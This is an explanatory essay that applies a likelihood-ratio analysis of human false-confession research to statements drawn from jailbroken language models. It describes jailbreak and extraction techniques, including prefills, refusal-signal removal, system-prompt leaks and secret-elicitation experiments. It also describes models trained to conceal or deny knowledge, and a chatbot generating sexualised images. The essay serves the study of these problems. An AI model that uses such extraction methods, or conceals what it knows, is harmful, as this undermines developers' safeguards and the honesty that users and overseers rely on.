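# Statements extracted from jailbroken language models as evidence about their training

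## Language models, jailbreaks and claims about training

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer in ways its developers meant to prevent. People who find a working jailbreak often then ask the model which company built it, what text it learned from, and what its hidden instructions are. The model's answer is an extracted statement, which they often publish as proof that its claims are true.

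Some of these statements have been corroborated, and others are false. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to output a document about its own values, some 14,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirming that the company had trained the model on a real document. By contrast, The Intercept reported that Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, used police interrogation tactics to get ChatGPT to endorse a written "confession" to a hack it had no means of carrying out. The two outputs differ in how they were produced, but both are fluent and specific, so a stranger could not tell from the wording which one to believe.

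### What training does to a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, adjusting the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text but is not yet trained to respond to a user. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that it may follow a question with another question, because questions in its training text often come in runs.

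Post-training turns the pretrained model into the assistant that people talk to. Developers first continue the next-token training on a small set of chosen dialogues in which an assistant answers well. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published every stage, that set came to about 0.65 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network rewards with high scores. A common variant skips the second network and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Annotators see only the text of the answers, and nobody in this process checks what an answer says about the model against the model's internal state, so the training rewards self-descriptions that read well.

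Commercial developers describe the same sequence in less detail. Anthropic's system card (the technical report released with a model) for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses that document to make synthetic training data and to rank responses. Weiss had extracted a version of the constitution before Anthropic published one.

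Training changes a model's weights but leaves the model no record of the process. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) explains that models store what they learned as numbers, which makes it hard to trace a piece of knowledge to its source. Models still give high probability to sequences they were trained on and sometimes repeat memorised phrases in unrelated contexts, though the effects of examples from earlier in a long run can fade. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses these facts to detect, from a model's outputs, traces of the training data and even of its order.

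A model that retains traces of a text may not be able to report that it was trained on it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know. To address this, they attached an identifier to each of 100,000 documents about fictitious people, trained a model on all of them, and then taught it to cite the identifiers for some. It could then cite the others reasonably well. A model can therefore learn to name its sources if developers add identifiers to the training data, which standard pretraining does not include.

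Training a model to follow a rule does not ensure that it can state the rule. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for explicitly listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. In another test, however, the model's self-reports were more accurate than a probe that read its internal representations.

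### What goes into a single answer

A model's answers depend on its weights and, in most commercial assistants, on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and usually hides from the user. The system prompt can be much shorter than the texts used in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 ran to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. The system prompt is in the input while the model answers, so the model can copy it out, whereas the model has to reconstruct a training document from its weights.

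Chance also affects a model's answers. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Šekrst asked a small OLMo 2 assistant "Are you conscious?" 25 times and got 23 denials and 2 assertions. A screenshot of either assertion would misrepresent how the model usually answered.

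A prefill is text that someone else writes as the opening of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends the technique to software developers for uses such as fixing an output format or keeping a character consistent in role play, and explains that the response continues from where the prefill ends. This complicates the use of transcripts as evidence. If the questioner wrote "Yes, I was trained on", the model wrote only the rest of the sentence, and the transcript may not show where the prefill ended. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefills, according to the release notes in Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), though Anthropic still tests how susceptible its models are to them and found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6. Prefills remain a concern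 for older transcripts and for models that people run on their own machines.

### What a jailbreak changes

Developers add refusals to models that could otherwise answer. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models without safeguards, which it uses in tests where refusals would hide what the model can do. Some safeguards are outside the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Developers now use several layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The same report found that training models to resist attacks had improved during 2025.

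Broadly, a jailbreak weakens a model's trained tendency to refuse but gives it no new access to its own history. It may release a memorised document that the model was trained to withhold. The model will still answer when its weights contain nothing on the subject, because pretraining taught it to produce plausible continuations. A plausible account with no causal link to the facts it describes is called a confabulation.

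A jailbreak also tends to add text for the answer to fit, such as a role for the model to play, a premise to accept, or an opening line to continue. An extracted statement therefore has at least two possible causes, because the person who obtained it has usually removed a restraint and added a suggestion at the same time.

In Šekrst's experiment, an assistant that denied being conscious 23 times in 25 asserted it 19 times in 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The guidelines may have been suppressing a "yes", but an instruction to ignore them also implies that they conceal something, and a model with nothing to conceal might well answer as if they did. Another variant counts against the first explanation. A request for a one-word answer without hedging, which favours neither answer, raised the number of assertions from 2 to 9. When asked to write a diary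 entry as itself, the same model described a human day, with river walks and birdsong, 24 times in 25, which nobody would call a disclosure. These figures come from a model of about one billion parameters (weights), and Šekrst cautions that a leading commercial assistant, with far more post-training, might behave differently.

A change of answer under a jailbreak is, by itself, weak evidence that the jailbreak released information the model had been withholding. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the model's statement is if its claim about training is true than if it is false.

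### Five kinds of claim

People use extracted statements to support five rather different claims.

Weiss's document and many copyright disputes depend on the claim that a particular text was in the training data. When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage is most of the evidence, and anything the model says about its source adds little.

The statement "These are my instructions" is about the system prompt, so the operator can quickly check it. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, pointed to an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without asking for approval. xAI lets users read Grok's system prompts, so in this case nobody had to rely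 on the model's output to learn what the prompt contained.

Claims about origin take the form "this company made me" or "that model taught me". The second is usually a claim of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. These claims are hard to interpret because a model can learn a name in innocent ways. The web text used to train OLMo 2 includes transcripts of assistants, and Anthropic's list of training sources includes synthetic data from other models.

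The statement "I was trained to behave like this" requires more of the model, which has to describe both its own tendencies and where they came from. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about themselves are generic, and points out that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), however, collects studies in which models predicted which questions they would get right, or learned to predict their own responses, at rates above chance. These results are enough to reject the view that every self-report is empty, but far from enough to justify trusting a particular statement about a particular training run.

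The last claim is "I did this, and here is why". After X, the social network that hosts Grok, suspended the chatbot's account, users asked Grok why. It gave a detailed answer, saying that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide and was banned for "hate speech". Vice reported that Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and replied that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had an interest in that version, but he was right that a chatbot has no information about a platform's moderation decisions unless somebody supplies it. Heaton's "confession" is the same kind of claim.

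### Specimen and testimony

An output can be evidence as a specimen or as testimony. A specimen is a trace of what the model has stored, whatever the model asserts about it. Testimony is a report, and its value depends on whether the model has access to what it reports. Weiss's document was a specimen. It came back almost unchanged in ten regenerations, which would point to a stored text whatever its subject. Grok's explanation of its suspension was testimony, and there was no sign that the model had access to the reasons.

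Šekrst sets two conditions for testimony. The "I" in the statement must refer to the system that produced it, and what the statement reports must be one of its causes. Someone who says it is raining meets the second condition because the rain is part of why they spoke. A model that states how its developers trained it meets the second condition only if that training, rather than general text about how companies train chatbots, produced the statement.

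A language model's statement can be good evidence about its training even when it is no evidence for what it asserts. Šekrst counted occurrences of "As an AI language model", the opening of a stock denial of consciousness, in training text for two families of models. The phrase did not occur in the Pile, an older pretraining collection. It occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection that stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the small set of dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2. An assistant's use of the phrase is therefore good evidence about which stage of training produced it. The denial has no value as evidence about whether the model is conscious, because the answer changes with the wording of the prompt and nothing links it to any state inside the model. Šekrst gives trained denials of consciousness no more credit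 than trained claims to it.

### Who relies on these statements

Journalists have made the most public mistakes. In January 2026, Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets reported in headlines that Grok had "apologized" for sexualised images of minors and was fixing its safeguards. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traced the apology to a user who had asked the chatbot to write a heartfelt one. Another user asked for a defiant non-apology and got one. Reuters later changed its headline. Readers were told that xAI had admitted fault and was acting on it, when it had done neither as far as anyone could show. Days later, a Wired review found that in under five minutes Grok had published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress.

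The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. A publisher in that position gains little from getting a chatbot to say it learned from the publisher's archive, because the defendant can probably get the same model to deny it. If the publisher relies on the chatbot's statement, an otherwise sound complaint may fail when that evidence is discredited.

Auditors and regulators face the opposite temptation, to accept a model's reassurances. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and it runs automated interviews in which the model answers questions about its own circumstances. An auditor who copies such an answer into a finding about training certifies a claim that nobody has checked, and a regulator who accepts a model's denial that it saw private data may close a case that should stay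 open. Some of these questions have better sources. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company used data from its own services and describes which users' data that covers. The provider's account is open to doubt on other grounds, but the provider can be held accountable for it.

Rival firms examine these statements for evidence that their models have been copied. When a model names a different firm as its maker, that firm may suspect distillation. If it makes a public accusation on that evidence alone, it risks having to retract it should the name turn out to come from ordinary web text. But dismissing every such answer could mean missing a competitor that did copy its model.

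## What pressure does to the value of a confession

A firm that suspects a rival of copying its model has to decide how much a statement from the rival's model should strengthen or weaken that suspicion. Detectives and juries face the same decision when a suspect confesses. Psychologists have run experiments on how strongly a confession indicates guilt, and on how much weaker that evidence becomes when the questioner applies more pressure.

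### The rule for weighing a statement

Write H for the claim, such as "this model learned from our archive", and S for the statement that somebody extracted, such as "yes, I learned from your archive". Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the investigator's estimate before hearing the statement. Under the same questioning, P(S | H) is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, and P(S | not H) is the probability if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is P(S | H) divided by P(S | not H). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, the estimate after hearing the statement. A ratio of 10 multiplies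 the odds by ten, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

A jailbroken model's admission that it learned from the archive may be worthless as evidence, because the jailbreak might get the same admission from a model that never saw the archive. People who publish extracted statements tend to think about P(S | H), the probability of the admission if the model did learn from the archive, which they expect to be very high once the jailbreak removes the model's restraint. They may be right, but pressure usually raises the probability of a false admission too. The ratio between the two probabilities would stay the same if pressure raised them in proportion, but a probability cannot go above 1. Once most guilty speakers confess, extra pressure can add few true confessions and many false ones.

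Because P(S | H) is at most 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/P(S | not H). If a way of questioning gets a "yes" half the time when the claim is false, a "yes" can at most double the odds that the claim is true, however often the method gets a "yes" when it is true.

### Students accused of cheating

Measuring the ratio requires questioning people known to be guilty and people known to be innocent in the same way. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) did this in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* with 330 undergraduates, 296 of whom remained in the analysis. Each student was paired with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and the two had to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty condition, the partner asked for help with a problem the student was supposed to solve alone, and most students broke the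 rules by helping. In the innocent condition, the partner never asked for help.

An experimenter who did not know which students had cheated then told each student that the pair had given the same wrong answer. He said that the professor in charge was upset and might treat it as cheating, and he asked the student to sign a statement admitting to sharing answers. If the student refused, he repeated the script up to three more times.

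The researchers varied two tactics, minimisation and a deal. In minimisation, the experimenter played down the offence by expressing sympathy and offering excuses, such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was". The deal was an offer to settle things quickly. A student who signed would keep the day's course credit and come back for one unpaid session, while a student who refused would have to face the professor. Some students encountered neither tactic, some one, and some both.

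| Questioning | Guilty who signed | Innocent who signed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after signing, if 20% had cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 66% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 56% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 53% |
| Both tactics | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 34% |

Suppose that 20 of every 100 students had cheated, which makes the prior odds of guilt 0.25. With neither tactic, a confession multiplies those odds by 7.67 to give 1.92, a 66% chance of guilt. With both, it multiplies them by 2.02 to give about 0.5, a 34% chance, so a student who confesses is more likely to be innocent than guilty. Per 100 students, questioning with neither tactic would yield about 14 confessions, 9 of them true, and questioning with both would yield about 52, 17 of them true. The tactics would therefore seem very effective to an interrogator who looked only at the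 number of confessions.

The confessions that the tactics added are even weaker evidence of guilt than the average confession. Using both tactics instead of neither raised the signing rate by 41 percentage points among the guilty and 37 among the innocent. Nobody questioned the same student both ways, but if everyone who would sign without the tactics would also sign with them, a confession that appears only because of the tactics has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Such a confession is the closest parallel to a "yes" that a jailbreak gets from a model that answered "no" to a plain question.

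Refusals, however, become more informative under pressure. Given the same prior probability of guilt, a student who refused to sign had a 13% chance of being guilty after mild questioning and a 5% chance after harsh questioning. Publishing only the admissions obtained under heavy pressure therefore omits the better evidence.

These figures are rough because each percentage comes from about 37 students. The 6% in the mildest condition is about two people, and one more innocent signature would have brought the ratio below 6. Russano and colleagues also found no statistically significant sign that the tactics affected guilty and innocent students differently. This is only a limited objection, because the ratio falls even when a tactic raises everyone's odds of signing by a similar factor. The guilty students' rate starts closer to 100%, so it rises proportionally less.

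The students were poor judges of what had influenced them. When they rated pressure from 0 to 10, innocent students gave higher ratings if the experimenter had used minimisation (5.24 against 3.45), but guilty students did not. The deal clearly raised the number of confessions but made no significant difference to the ratings.

### How innocent people come to confess

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), an update of the American Psychology-Law Society's 2010 scientific review, distinguishes voluntary, compliant and internalised false confessions. A voluntary one comes without any pressure from the police. About 200 people claimed to have kidnapped the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932, and others have confessed to gain notoriety or, more often, to protect the real culprit.

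In a compliant confession, the suspect knows they are innocent but signs to end the interrogation or to get something in return. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed to taking part in a rape, each playing down his own role and expecting to go home. They retracted their confessions at once, but a court convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

In an internalised confession, the suspect comes to believe the accusation. In 1973 police told Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old who had found his mother dead, that he had failed a lie-detector test. He began to doubt himself, then concluded that "it really looks like I did it", and eventually described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. He had not killed her, and the memory was a confabulation. Reilly was apparently sincere, so a listener who judged only whether he was lying would have reached the wrong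 verdict.

The best-known laboratory demonstration is Kassin and Kiechel's *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). The experimenters warned students not to touch one key, had them type at a slow or fast pace, and then accused each of damaging the computer by pressing it. No student had pressed the key, and all denied it at first. In some sessions, an accomplice then claimed to have seen the student hit it. This false evidence raised the share who signed a confession from 48% to 94%. Students who had typed fast and faced the false witness were also more likely than those who had typed slowly with no witness to believe they had pressed the key and to invent details of how.

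All of these students were innocent, so the experiment measures only P(S | not H), which is enough to apply the ceiling. If 94% of innocent people sign, a signature can multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1.06. Kassin and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Nash and Wade showed innocent participants in a gambling task doctored video of themselves taking money from the bank. Most came to believe they had taken the money, and all of them confessed, so a confession obtained this way is no evidence of guilt.

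The rates vary a good deal with the set-up. PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* reports that in a later computer-crash experiment by Perillo and Kassin, the accusation alone got confessions from a quarter of the innocent participants, about half the rate in 1996. The direction of the effect is more consistent. A meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues, which pooled the available experiments, found that the odds of a false confession were 2.9 times higher with false evidence than with direct questioning, and 2.6 times higher with minimisation. It also found that accusatory interrogation in general multiplied the odds of a false confession by 3.8 and cut the odds of a true one almost in half, compared with interviews that aim to gather information. In Russano's experiment, by contrast, pressure produced some additional true confessions.

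Even a bluff can lead innocent people to confess. Perillo and Kassin told some innocent participants that the computer had recorded their keystrokes, without saying what the recording showed, and these participants confessed more often than those who weren't told this. This is probably because innocent people expect the recording to clear them, so they see little risk in signing a confession now.

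### Yield and shift

People differ in how readily they give way under pressure, and in the 1980s the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a test to measure this. The interviewer reads out a short story, checks how much of it the person remembers, and then asks 20 questions. According to *A systematic review on the relationship between self-esteem and interrogative suggestibility*, 15 of the questions are suggestive and 5 are "true". A suggestive question presupposes something that was not in the story, and the "yield" score counts how many of these presuppositions the person accepts. The interviewer then says the person has made mistakes and asks the questions again. The "shift" score counts how many answers change. The total suggestibility score is first-round yield plus shift.

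The two scores measure different weaknesses. Yield depends mostly on cognitive factors such as memory, while shift is related to anxiety and self-esteem. Bain and Baxter (2000) gave the test to 56 people, using either a friendly or an abrupt interviewer. The abrupt manner raised the shift and total scores, but first answers to leading questions seemed to depend less on it. A polite interviewer can therefore still get false answers by asking questions that contain them. Shift also counts changes in any direction, so a changed answer after criticism shows that the criticism had an effect but not that the new answer is closer to the truth.

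A reader can check for yield by looking at whether the question suggested the answer. Checking for shift requires the earlier questions and answers too, because the last answer alone doesn't show whether it changed under pressure.

### Details that came from the questioner

Police and juries often believe a confession because it contains details that only the culprit could have known. They assume that an innocent person would almost never produce those details, so that P(S | not H) is close to zero. Garrett (2015), in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, examined the confessions of 66 people in the United States whom DNA tests later cleared. Of these confessions, 62 (94%) contained such inside information. These people were innocent, so the details must nearly always have come from the police.

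This is called contamination. Details pass from the questioner to the speaker and are then mistaken for the speaker's own knowledge. Some detectives feed facts to a suspect deliberately, while others do it without noticing, by asking leading questions, showing photographs of the scene, or mentioning facts they assume the suspect already knows. Police training warns against this, and in 13 of the 14 recent cases that went to trial, the detectives denied disclosing anything. Their denials are of limited use, because a detective who disclosed a detail by accident would sincerely deny it.

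Jamie Lee Peterson's confession in Michigan changed to fit the investigators' theory. His first account had no accomplice, but after DNA tests excluded him, the police needed a second man to explain the results, and Peterson added one. In the 1960s, New York police questioned 19-year-old George Whitmore for 26 hours, and he produced a 61-page confession to crimes including a double murder. The confession was full of accurate, unpublished details about the scene, but Whitmore had been in another state on the day of the murders, watching Martin Luther King's speech on television.

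Johnny Williams was apparently the only one of the 66 whose interrogation the police recorded from beginning to end. The officers hoped he would volunteer specifics, so they told him only the basic charges and some lies about the evidence against him. He eventually said "I guess I did it", but could not describe what he had done. One case cannot prove much, but it fits the idea that the rich detail in the other confessions came from the interrogators.

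Detail makes even a false confession more persuasive. Appleby and colleagues found that all 20 false confessions they analysed described sights and sounds, and 40% expressed remorse. Mock jurors convicted more often after reading a detailed confession than after reading a bare admission. Kassin and colleagues filmed prisoners confessing both to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. Neither students nor police investigators could reliably tell the true confessions from the false ones, though the police were more confident in their answers.

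A detail can still be strong evidence if the questioner did not know it beforehand and someone later confirms it from another source. That source has to be independent of the confession, but hearing about a confession can influence what a witness says. In one experiment, participants had been sitting with a person who was then suspected of theft. Of those who heard that she denied it, 95% stood by her alibi, compared with 45% of those who heard that she had admitted it. Likelihood ratios for two pieces of evidence can simply be multiplied only if neither piece influenced the other, which is one reason why legal rules on corroboration take into account where the supporting evidence came from.

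### Cheap confessions in the laboratory

Critics object that a student who signs a confession about a computer key risks very little, while a murder suspect risks decades in prison. The Forensic Panel's *Study of False Confession Research Reveals Critical Gaps That Mislead Courts* (2025), a press release from a forensic consultancy, promotes a review that makes this argument. It adds that weak research helps guilty people pass as wrongly convicted. The consultancy has its own interest in what courts accept as expertise, but the point about stakes is fair. Russano and colleagues conceded in 2005 that confession rates would probably be lower in real cases, though they expected the underlying psychological processes to be the same.

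Real interrogations involve higher stakes than laboratory experiments, but they also apply more pressure. Most police interrogations take between half an hour and two hours. Drizin and Leo studied 125 proven false confessions, and in the cases with a recorded length, the interrogations averaged 16.3 hours, which no ethics committee would allow in an experiment on students. Garrett found that 61 of his 66 false confessors had been interrogated for more than three hours, and most of them had confessed to a crime that included murder, so high stakes do not prevent false confessions.

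A meta-analysis by Otgaar and colleagues compared experiments and field studies on how strongly suggestibility is associated with confessing falsely. The difference in suggestibility between false confessors and others was 0.33 standard deviations in experiments and 1.09 in field studies. On this measure, laboratory work understates the problem. In field studies, however, researchers often cannot be certain which confessions were false.

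Exoneration records do not show how often innocent suspects confess or how often confessions are false either, because they cover only wrongful convictions that were overturned. Of the first 250 people whom DNA testing cleared in the United States, 40 (16%) had falsely confessed. Kassin and colleagues put the share of DNA exonerations involving a false confession at nearly 30%, a later figure that also counts cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the person cleared. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which includes cases without DNA evidence, 13% had confessed. These field data show that people falsely confess to terrible crimes, and under what conditions, but only experiments give a likelihood ratio, and only for situations that researchers can ethically create.

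### From people to models

The arithmetic applies to a language model because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the speaker, but much of the psychology does not apply. After Heaton got ChatGPT to endorse a confession, Kassin told The Intercept that the chatbot lacks vulnerabilities such as stress, fatigue and sleep deprivation, and asked who could be safe if even ChatGPT would confess. That inference seems weak. Developers train chatbots on what people like to read, and a chatbot loses nothing by agreeing, so it may well confess where a person would not. For the same reason, the students' 43% is not a sound estimate for a model, and researchers have to measure the rate for the model and the method of questioning at issue.

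People tend to believe confessions because they run against the speaker's interest. A model that "admits" its maker copied a rival faces no trial or prison, so its admission deserves none of that extra credit. The critics' complaint about laboratory confessions applies better to models than it does to people.

The problem of contamination applies to language models almost unchanged, though in one respect it is easier to trace. A complete log of a conversation shows every word the questioner supplied, a record the police could not provide in 65 of Garrett's 66 cases. The log has to include earlier attempts and any prefill, which people who post screenshots usually leave out. A model can also draw details from the text it learned from, which no log will show. If newspapers had already discussed a rumour about a company's training data, the model could repeat it without any hint from the questioner.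 A detail counts as inside knowledge only if it could not have come from the conversation or the public record.

An investigator can question a model thousands of times, each from a fresh start, whereas a human suspect remembers earlier interrogations. Repetition shows how often the model makes a statement under a given form of questioning, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on a single answer that may be unusual. But a thousand repetitions are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence that the statement is true. If a jailbreak would get a "yes" whether or not the claim were true, no number of "yes" answers supports the claim.

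The investigator also needs P(S | not H), and estimating it requires asking the model questions with known answers. Suppose a jailbroken model is asked about 100 documents that its developer has confirmed using and 100 that were written after training ended. If the model claims it was trained on 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and its claim about a disputed document raises the probability that the document was used from a prior of 20% to only 27%. If it claims just 2 of the second group, the ratio is 45, and an identically worded claim raises the probability to 92%.

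The number of known answers limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the model makes no false claims in 100 independent tests, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 tests with no false claims. Repeated questions about the same document do not count as independent tests. The known cases also have to resemble the disputed one. A model might correctly deny training on an obscure newsletter but falsely claim training on a famous newspaper, because people expect such an answer to include famous newspapers. An investigator who tested it only on obscure newsletters would set P(S | not H) far too low.

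## Jailbreaks that release what a model was trained to withhold

Developers train models to deny or conceal some things. The best argument for trusting an extracted statement is that this training changes the models' answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, so a jailbreak that undoes the denial should bring the answer nearer the truth. If this release argument is right, pressure should add many true statements and few false ones. Pressure on Russano's students added both in similar numbers, but a model trained to conceal something might behave differently. Researchers have tested this on models whose hidden knowledge they could check, either because the facts are public or because they planted the secret themselves.

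### Denials that developers train

The argument starts from the sound observation that a model's answer to a plain question may itself be a trained response. *DenialBench*, the survey behind *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, covers 115 models with about 40 conversations each. In each conversation, the model picked a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then described what its thinking had been like. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences or experiences in 82–95% of conversations, and OLMo 2 did so in 82–87%. Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time but experiences 85% of the time.

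Denial rates cluster by developer, which suggests that they reflect company policy more than anything inside the models. OLMo 2's high denial rate also fits Šekrst's finding that the model's fine-tuning dialogues contain many stock denials. A denial isn't evidence either way if the developer trained the model to produce it regardless of the truth.

The survey has no independent measure of whether any model is conscious, so it can show that a model's answers are inconsistent but not which answer is accurate, even when the model says "yes" under pressure. The survey's author also argues that a model trained to misreport its preferences can't be trusted to describe itself on other subjects. This is plausible, but the survey did not test whether models with high denial rates give worse self-reports on those subjects.

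### Facts that censored models withhold

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain political subjects, so researchers can study concealment without first training a model to conceal something. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) assembled 90 questions on 12 such subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They drew more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and checked those facts with another model. They chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely, so the error rates are higher than they would be for a random set of questions about China.

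Some of the researchers' techniques changed the input by telling the model to be honest, prefilling its response, placing sample exchanges before the question, or replacing the usual chat format with plain text. Others changed the model itself by removing an internal signal associated with refusal, adding one associated with honesty, or fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The table compares plain questioning with the two techniques that the researchers also tried on larger models.

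| Model | Technique | Known facts stated per answer | Answers with at least one falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain question | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain text, no chat format | 54% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sample exchanges first | 72% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Plain question | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Plain text, no chat format | 29% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Sample exchanges first | 34% | 48% |
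| DeepSeek-R1 | Plain question | 15% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plain text, no chat format | 62% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Sample exchanges first | 74% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | Plain question | 82% | 4% |

The DeepSeek results fit the release argument. The model stated four or five times as many of the facts, and far fewer of its answers contained a falsehood. None of the techniques supplied the facts, so the facts must have been in the weights. Suggestion is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because sample exchanges about unrelated matters also made answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues think some of the best techniques work by impairing the model's ability to hide information rather than by encouraging honesty.

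A model that refuses less often is not necessarily more honest. Removing the smaller Qwen model's refusal signal cut refusals from 18% to under 1%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%. When sample exchanges preceded the question, the model stated more true facts but also made slightly more false claims. Instructing the larger Qwen model to be completely honest only lowered its rate of false answers from 37% to 35%.

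Asking repeatedly helped. When the researchers pooled ten answers per question from DeepSeek-R1 in plain text, correct statements outnumbered contradictions for 87% of the facts, and the reverse was true for only 2%.

These are all facts about the world, not about the model's training. A model can learn about Tiananmen Square from thousands of pretraining documents written by people unconnected to its developer. Pretraining text usually has no such coverage of the model's own training, because most of the relevant documents are private or didn't exist when the text was collected. Showing that a jailbreak can release suppressed history is therefore only weak evidence that it can release a list of training sources.

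A closer test is to ask a model about its own safety training and compare its answers with the training data. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) did this with Tulu 3, an open model whose public safety data covers 36 topics. A method that used prefills to get the model to list forbidden topics recovered 83% of the 36. Asking the model directly for such a list recovered 77%, so the prefill method added little.

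Plain asking and prefilling both found every topic in categories such as harmful language, privacy and misinformation, which anyone familiar with chatbots could guess. The topics both methods missed included requests for the model to share a dream or express curiosity, which are harder to guess. A model can therefore produce a correct list from general knowledge about assistants, without access to its own training. Prefilling made more difference with a version of DeepSeek-R1, where it revealed politically sensitive topics that plain asking did not. Rager and colleagues still warn that a prefill can introduce the evaluator's own biases, so they counted a listed topic only if the model refused requests about it in separate conversations.

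### Secrets that researchers plant

When researchers train a secret into a model, they can check what it says about its training against what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained open models to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. Some had a secret word, which they hinted at but never said. Another followed a coded instruction in its input without revealing what the instruction was. Two more learned from 500 examples to treat the user as a woman or as a man. The answers in those examples assumed the user's gender, for instance when giving advice on daily iron intake. When asked directly, both models said they could not determine the user's gender.

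A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It guessed the user's gender correctly 50% of the time after direct questions, no better than chance, and 95–98% of the time when the researchers used a prefill or had the tested model write the user's side of the conversation. Its score for the coded instruction rose from 13% to about 96%. The researchers tested both a "female" and a "male" version, so a technique that always produced the same answer would have scored 50% on gender. If the errors were spread evenly between the versions, the likelihood ratio for the answers obtained with these techniques was between about 20 and 40.

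This is the strongest result in favour of the release argument, because the model had learned the information in training and the question didn't contain the answer. The statement "You are a woman" is good evidence that the training examples assumed a female user, but it isn't reliable evidence about the person typing.

The secret word was much harder to extract. The auditor guessed it 1% of the time after direct questions and 4–7% with the same two techniques. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the word. The auditor did much better using hints the model gave in normal use, guessing the word 42% of the time.

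All of these models learned their secret in a single round of fine-tuning. Knowledge that a commercial model learns over several stages of training may be more diffuse and harder to extract.

### A planted objective

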